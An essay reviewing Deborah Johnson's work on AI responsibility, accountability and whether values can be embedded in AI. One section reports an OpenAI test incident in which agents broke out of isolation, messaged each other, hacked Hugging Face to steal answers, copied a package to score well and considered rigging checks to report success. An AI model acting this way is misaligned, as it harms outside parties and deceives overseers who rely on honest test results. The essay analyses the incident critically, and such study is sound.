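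Motivation is also not always a reason to hold only humans responsible. If the point of responsibility is to change behaviour, and a machine changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame, then perhaps people should hold the machine responsible too, and Thomas Hellström suggested something like this in 2013. The best reply is that engineers can correct a machine without holding it responsible, and that blaming the machine would reduce the pressure on engineers to correct it. The motivational argument for blaming humans is weakest in the case of the superintelligence. The threat of blame might make today's designers careful, but once they are dead, blaming them motivates only whoever is building the next machine.

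### The responsibility gap

Holding people responsible may do good and still be unfair to them. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which change their own rules as they operate leave a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls such a machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does. In his example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. Rob Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007, concluding that using autonomous weapons is unethical because neither the programmer, the commander nor the weapon itself could fairly bear responsibility for what the weapon did.

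Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who gave the robot dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. This is convincing in the dog's case, because anyone could foresee that a galloping robot might run into someone. But it does not explain who is responsible for a harm that even a careful designer would not have foreseen.

For that kind of harm, they argue more broadly that releasing a machine able to hurt people is itself a human act, so the people who release it are responsible for the consequences. This is close to Johnson's 2006 remark about the risk of releasing something that nobody fully understands. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) separates two decisions that Matthias and Sparrow treat as one: using a technology that nobody understands or controls, and accepting that nobody will answer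 for it. The first decision does not commit people to the second. Johnson points out that strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and that some writers think engineers take on this kind of responsibility when they enter the profession.

Johnson also rejects the assumption that machines will inevitably become less controllable. In 2012, a US Department of Defense report proposed emphasizing robots' autonomy less and their support for human decisions more. She says that if a responsibility gap does open, it will be because people chose to let it.

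Under strict liability, a society can make a firm pay for an accident that it took every reasonable care to prevent. That does not fully answer Matthias, who was asking whether anyone deserves blame. Johnson avoids that question by treating the responsibility at issue as accountability, a duty to explain oneself and face the consequences. In that sense she is right that no technology, however complicated, makes human responsibility impossible, though it may still be missing in practice. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates a gap in accountability but not in culpability.

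### Who must answer to whom

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) explains what people would have to build to close that kind of gap. She starts from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a company's customers or a friend whose secret the actor has given away. Johnson adds that accountability is a social practice that people develop over time to restrain power.

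This addition matters when the parties disagree. Suppose a citizens' group demands to know what chemicals a factory is releasing into the water, and the company replies that no law requires it to say. Bovens's definition seems to imply there is no accountability here, because only the citizens' group believes the company owes an explanation. Johnson thinks the demand may help create the obligation by leading more people to expect an answer.

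Johnson's model of a mature practice is the investigation of a collapsed bridge. If a beam failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly or the authorities let too much weight onto the bridge. Each job has its own standards, so each group has something specific to answer for. There are few such standards for algorithms. Designers choose the data, weight the features and judge when a model is accurate enough, mostly without public norms. Organizations then adopt the algorithms as they see fit.

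Many critics of algorithmic decisions want companies to disclose how their algorithms work. Johnson thinks this can help, but only to a limited extent. An explanation is useful only to an audience that can understand it, and even the designers of a learning system may not know exactly how it reaches its results. Companies can also invoke trade secrecy, and they choose what to reveal.

Full disclosure would not be enough either. Suppose a parole board relies on a program's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, and an expert finds that the estimate depends heavily on the prisoner's postcode. The finding would not settle whether the designers should have left postcodes out, or whether the board should have used the program at all. To decide those questions, a forum needs norms for designing and using such programs, and people it can question. The program cannot take their place, because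 it has no obligations and cannot face consequences.

Johnson leaves open what the sanctions should be and where the questioning should happen. She is also rather generous to empty gestures. She says that when a company accused of harming the environment publishes a report about its charitable work, it still reinforces the idea that the public is entitled to an explanation. But companies may also learn from such cases that publishing a report is enough.

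### The models that cheated

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case that Johnson and Verdicchio would once have called futuristic. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each of the 898 tasks had a hidden answer for the model to retrieve, and no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of them. OpenAI meant the agents (copies of the models, each working through a task over many steps) to work separately and without the internet. But they found ways to get online and leave one another messages, looked for answers elsewhere, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) observes that this would have been a serious crime if a human had done it.

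OpenAI also reports a smaller incident that is closer to Volkswagen's. An agent told to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces notes in which OpenAI models, during training, considered making a check always report success, which would effectively have been a defeat device.

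Johnson and Verdicchio's triad fits the July incident fairly well. OpenAI was the user, the agents took the designer's role, and the code they wrote was the artifact. But Volkswagen's managers wanted their cars to pass the test, whereas OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, and it could learn nothing about that from a stolen answer. The agents pursued the goal OpenAI had assigned, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted. The triad does not account for this difference, because its designer works towards what the user wants.

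Their advice to go back to the triad that produced the AI is more useful. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. The company ran the tests without the safeguards it provides to customers, and later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also did not use its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

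All of these were human choices, as Johnson would expect. Her emphasis on such choices has some independent support. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often on one of its evaluations, and concluded that how developers train a model makes a substantial difference.

OpenAI could not easily claim that nobody foresaw cheating. On 26 June METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the July incident. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the length at which a model has an even chance of success. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The scale of the July incident was harder to foresee, because the agents pooled their discoveries and used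 previously unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore took a known kind of risk without knowing its size, which is the situation Johnson describes in her reply to Matthias.

The incident fits less well with what Johnson and Verdicchio said about limits. They could still point out that OpenAI gave the agents the ability to run code. But knowing this did not let OpenAI rule out a break-in the way a Roomba's owner can rule out that it will fly.

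Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. Johnson and Verdicchio would treat the talk of refusing as a metaphor, and the written reasoning does not prove them wrong, since a program might produce such sentences without having intentions. Either way, OpenAI's staff could change the training, tests and monitoring, so there is still a practical reason to question the staff.

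The triad has one place for the user and one for the designer, so it does not show how to divide the blame among the groups involved here. A single company trained the models, set the tests and guarded the network, with different people doing each job, and others outside the company made the software whose flaws the agents used. The Blog of the APA (2023) calls it difficult to make a clear case for any particular division of blame between the developers of such systems and the institutions that use them. Johnson would have each group answer for its own part, as after a bridge collapse, but that requires a standard for each part and a forum that can impose consequences. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an independent investigation, but the consequences that OpenAI describes, such as pausing some of its training, were self-imposed.

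An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anyone who ignores that rule can be held responsible for breaking it, but it is harder to say what the team that saw the warning signs in May should be held responsible for.

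## Can values be built into AI?

Johnson's account of responsibility is mainly about what people should do after a system has caused harm. Many AI researchers hope to prevent the harm by giving systems good values from the start, which they describe as embedding values in AI or aligning AI with them. Johnson and Verdicchio think this language misrepresents both values and AI. They reject the idea that values can exist in an artifact or its code, and they worry that this idea leads people to expect programmers to solve problems they can't solve alone.

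### Why values are not in the code

Johnson and Verdicchio (2023), in *Ethical AI Is Not about AI*, question the equation "Ethics + AI = Ethical AI." Adding two things seems to require that they be of the same kind, so Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether ethics is computational, and whether social conventions and practices could be what ethics and AI have in common. They make the case at greater length in their 2024 paper on the entanglement of AI and values.

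Johnson and Verdicchio use a definition from psychology, in which a value is something that a person or group regards as important. They are interested in social values, such as equality and privacy, which people learn from their families and communities. These values are abstract, so people have to interpret them, and the interpretations change. Respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to think it required doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Some companies now take privacy to mean having a complicated policy that customers accept without reading, and campaigners call this a sham.

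A program by itself is a string of zeros and ones. A programmer may let 0 stand for "male" and 1 for "female", but the digits mean this only because people agree that they do. Another programmer may want further codes for non-binary users. Bias is even harder to find in the code, because people can observe it only after running the program and interpreting the results. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that people attribute values to a system because of how it affects things they care about in a particular social setting.

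They think "embedding" is also the wrong word for an AI system in the wider sense, which includes people and institutions. Those people already have values, so nobody needs to insert any. The values also change, because technology and society keep shaping each other.

The argument that values and code are different kinds of thing is weaker than it looks. Johnson and Verdicchio say that people sometimes put an interpretation of a value into law, as with the value of life and the laws against murder. But without the courts and citizens that give it meaning, a statute is only ink on paper. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that a law is a social thing, but by their own account a program in use is also more than digits. They allow computer scientists to say that a line of code instantiates a value, if this helps them work, and object only to speaking this way in public. Their case therefore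 depends largely on their more practical claim that nobody can explain or correct a system's effects on what people value by looking at the code alone.

### The job advertisement

Their best evidence for this claim is *Algorithmic Bias?*, a study by the marketing scholars Lambrecht and Tucker (2019). The scholars worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and advertised it on Facebook in 191 countries. The advertisement had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", and they asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18.

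When someone loads a page, Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The outcome depends on the most each advertiser will pay for a click and on a prediction of how likely the person is to click. The website offered up to 20 cents per click for both men and women, and raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

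Facebook displayed the advertisement about 2.5 million times to men and just under 2 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, the figure for men was 45% higher. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, against 0.131%), which suggests that the gap did not arise because Facebook had learned that women were less interested. Women were also the more active users of Facebook. To test whether the program had picked up local prejudice, Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries by women's schooling, employment and legal equality. None of these explained the gap in how many people the advertisement reached.

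The remaining explanation was price. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more, on average, to reach women, and the difference was largest for women between 25 and 44. Shops may have been willing to pay more for women's attention because, in data from a separate online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts. The careers website had set the same bid limit for everyone, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. In *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker told Scientific American that the same thing could happen with advertisements for housing, insurance or health care.

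Lambrecht and Tucker call their explanation suggestive rather than conclusive because they could not see how Facebook's program worked. They did find that men saw similar advertisements more often than women on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, however, women also clicked less often, which may have widened the gap there.

Johnson and Verdicchio say the gender bias was not in the code. Lambrecht and Tucker make a similar point about proposals to have companies publish their algorithms. A regulator who read this algorithm would probably have found a program that kept advertisers' costs down, but could not have predicted the result without knowing other advertisers' bids.

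This argument is convincing about the bias, but it doesn't show that the code had nothing to do with values. As far as outsiders could tell, the program took account of cost and likely clicks but not of whether women saw as many career advertisements as men, and somebody decided what it would take into account. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could let advertisers spread an advertisement equally across groups, which would mostly mean changing the code.

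The researchers also tried to even out the numbers by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook refused the advertisement because its rules, which it linked to US law on employment discrimination, barred aiming job advertisements at one sex. A rule against discrimination had stopped the researchers from correcting an apparently discriminatory result, and work on the auction program alone would not have revealed this.

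Users can also be part of the system, as they were with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Internet trolls on Twitter deliberately fed Tay offensive language, it picked up slurs, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio are willing to call Tay racist, provided that "Tay" includes the people it learned from. They doubt that Microsoft's programmers could have solved the problem by rewriting the code, because the programmers would also have needed to keep up with a society's attitudes and control whom Tay talked to. Tay also gave people a new example of what racism could be, and Johnson and Verdicchio think the word "embedding" hides this kind of change in meaning.

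### Intended, embedded and realized values

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends the idea that artifacts can embed values. He distinguishes embedded values from intended values, which designers aim at, and realized values, which result from use. A value is embedded if the designers aimed at it and their design promotes it when people use the artifact properly. A sea dike embeds safety because engineers designed it to prevent floods and it does. People can kill with a bread knife, but it does not embed killing, because nobody designed it for that.

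The distinction helps designers decide what to change. If a sound design produces bad results because people misuse it, designers can try to change how people use it. If the design never promoted the value, they have to change the design. If it causes unforeseen harm, they may have to aim at a value they had not considered, such as fairness.

Johnson and Verdicchio object to the idea that values can be embedded in AI, using the example of Iron Dome, Israel's AI-based missile defence. They imagine that it intercepts every missile, so that "defending Israeli lives" is an intended, embedded and realized value. Hamas then finds a tactic that works, such as firing rockets whose flight is too short for interception, and Israelis die even though nobody has changed the code. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has now been "disembedded", and whether Hamas did this. They also point out that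 some people have always seen Iron Dome as a tool of hegemony rather than a defence of lives.

Van de Poel can answer the first part quite easily by saying that the realized value has changed but the embedded value has not, just as a dike still embeds safety when an unprecedented storm sends water over the top. His answer depends on what counts as normal circumstances, and for a missile defence these surely include an enemy looking for weaknesses. Somebody has to judge how resourceful an enemy the designers should have planned for, which makes the concept less tidy but not useless.

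The second part exposes a deeper disagreement. Johnson and Verdicchio define values by what people regard as important, whereas Van de Poel connects them to good reasons, because people sometimes care about things that are not worth caring about. Johnson and Verdicchio can easily explain why people describe Iron Dome so differently, but it is unclear how, under their definition, any of these people could be mistaken. Van de Poel allows for mistakes, but he then has to explain which reasons are good ones.

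They also complain that he is unclear about whether values are in the code or in the larger system. This is a little unfair, since he explicitly counts people and institutions among the parts of an AI system. He would agree with them about the job advertisement. Nobody designed Facebook's auction to keep women from seeing the advertisement, so by his definition the auction does not embed that bias.

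More recently the two sides have come closer, and Johnson could accept nearly all of what Kudina and van de Poel (2024) say in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*. They discuss a program that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Several mathematical measures of fairness conflict, so designers cannot choose between them without knowing who is most at risk from a wrong decision. Even a good choice will not make the system fair if civil servants are not free to depart from the program's advice, or if citizens cannot object and appeal. Kudina and van de Poel want designers to consider institutions, culture and governance as well as the technology. They also say that values guide people in difficult situations but arise from how people live with technology.

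Van de Poel keeps a way to assess a design before anyone has used it. Engineers choosing between two dikes need to judge which is safer without waiting to see what values people attribute to each after a flood.

### Can a trained model embed a value?

Johnson's own earlier work gives some support to van de Poel. In 2006 she argued that designers give artifacts intentionality, and that artifacts are therefore far from neutral. If designers can put intentionality into a landmine, it isn't obvious why they can't also put a value into it.

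Johnson could say that exploding under a certain weight is how the mine behaves, while calling it a protection or an atrocity expresses what matters to someone. That would make her earlier and later positions consistent, but it would also make the later one less radical, because van de Poel's embedded values are largely designed tendencies to behave in certain ways. Johnson and Verdicchio concede that artifacts have characteristics that lead people to attribute values to them. And although people can observe bias only in a program's effects, the tendency to produce those effects may still be in the program, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

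This matters most for AI models that companies train to behave in particular ways. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI also wants them to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation.

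According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Suppose training makes a model reliably truthful in this way with all sorts of users, including in situations its developers never tested. That stable disposition would count as an embedded value in van de Poel's sense, because OpenAI aimed at honesty and the model would promote it in proper use. It would not follow that the model itself regards honesty as important, just as a dike can protect people from floods without caring about them. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that only people hold values is therefore no objection to saying that honesty is embedded in the model.

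OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new ways of training them to internalize the principles, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Van de Poel's terms describe this well, as a gap between intended and embedded values, but it is harder to describe if values are only what people attribute to a system.

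His definition also has trouble with trained models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its training had also reinforced a tendency to cheat on tests. Nobody intended this tendency, so it cannot be an embedded value on his account, although it may be as stable as the honesty OpenAI wanted. For such models, it would be better to ask what dispositions they have and, separately, whether anyone intended them.

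Johnson and Verdicchio are more convincing when they say that values need interpretation. OpenAI counts following relevant social and professional norms as part of "care", and these norms vary by place and change over time. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show a model or a reader what to do in the hard cases. If he is right, people could agree on all five values and still disagree about what a model should do.

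Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, find that governments and businesses now deliberately shape the values of generative AI, and that this causes conflict within and between societies. OpenAI, aware of the problem, explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue on their own. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." It prefers a chain of command, in which developers direct applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

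This is both a division of authority among people and a property of a program, so Johnson would recognize it as part of a sociotechnical system. But OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the outer boundaries, so the questions she asked in 2007 about who shapes the Internet apply here with little change.

### What recoding cannot do

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can solve some of the problems with AI and values, but they say it must involve much more than recoding. They do not want to leave redesign to engineers and computer scientists, because the social relations, arrangements and concepts around a program also need attention, and engineers have no special authority over these. In the case of the job advertisement, these would have included the law on discrimination and the way advertisers bid.

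Johnson and Verdicchio make a related point about the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they submitted their paper in October 2022. The proposal would ban AI systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk, including systems that manipulate vulnerable people, such as talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. They say that the meanings of words such as "unacceptable", "manipulation" and "dangerous" are social, depend on context and are open to debate.

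The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. It lists the practices it bans, but officials and courts will have to keep deciding what counts as manipulation, so legislators cannot give engineers a finished definition to write into code. Courts have long worked with words like "reasonable" and "negligent", so this is no reason to think the Act will fail, and Johnson and Verdicchio don't suggest that it is. But they don't discuss who should interpret "manipulation" or how citizens could challenge the interpretation.

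Johnson is more specific about deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio that often show people saying or doing things they never did. In *What to do about deepfakes*, Johnson and Diakopoulos (2021) expect the response to come from platforms, journalists, policymakers and technical experts together. One person may write the software, another use it to make a video, a company host the result and thousands pass it on, so each can blame the others. Johnson and Diakopoulos hold each of them responsible for what they do and for failing to prevent harm when they could have.

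Their main example is DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nude images. Its developer reportedly said he had not expected it to spread so widely, and he withdrew it. They reply that the harm was easy to foresee, because he had designed the tool "for a purpose that inherently objectifies women." The criticism is reasonable, but it sounds very much like a claim that the app has a value embedded in it. It is hard to see how Johnson could make the point as forcefully if the objectification were only something people attributed to the app afterwards.

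Most of the advice in *What To Do About Deepfakes* is for technical experts. Johnson and Diakopoulos want those who publish a new method of making fakes to explain how to detect the results. They suggest tools that would alert people when their likeness appears online, though these would need data from the platforms and would raise privacy problems. They also want better verification, since the detectors of the time could be more than 90% accurate on familiar material but did worse on unfamiliar material. These proposals are useful, and most require cooperation from people outside engineering. Their main points about the law are that it is difficult to decide where to punish a deepfake's maker and that regulation of platforms has to respect free speech.

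Johnson's writing on values and AI goes little further than this towards policy. She mostly shows people where to look. A regulator who applied her approach to the job advertisement would examine the auction, the other advertisers and the discrimination rules as well as the code, and would probably find more ways to intervene. The regulator would still have to decide how much more advertisers should pay so that women see career advertisements as often as men, and whether the platforms should bear some of the cost. Lambrecht and Tucker warn that reducing apparent bias may conflict with using markets to allocate advertising efficiently. Johnson thinks the people affected should have a say in such decisions, but she does not explain how to weigh the two aims.
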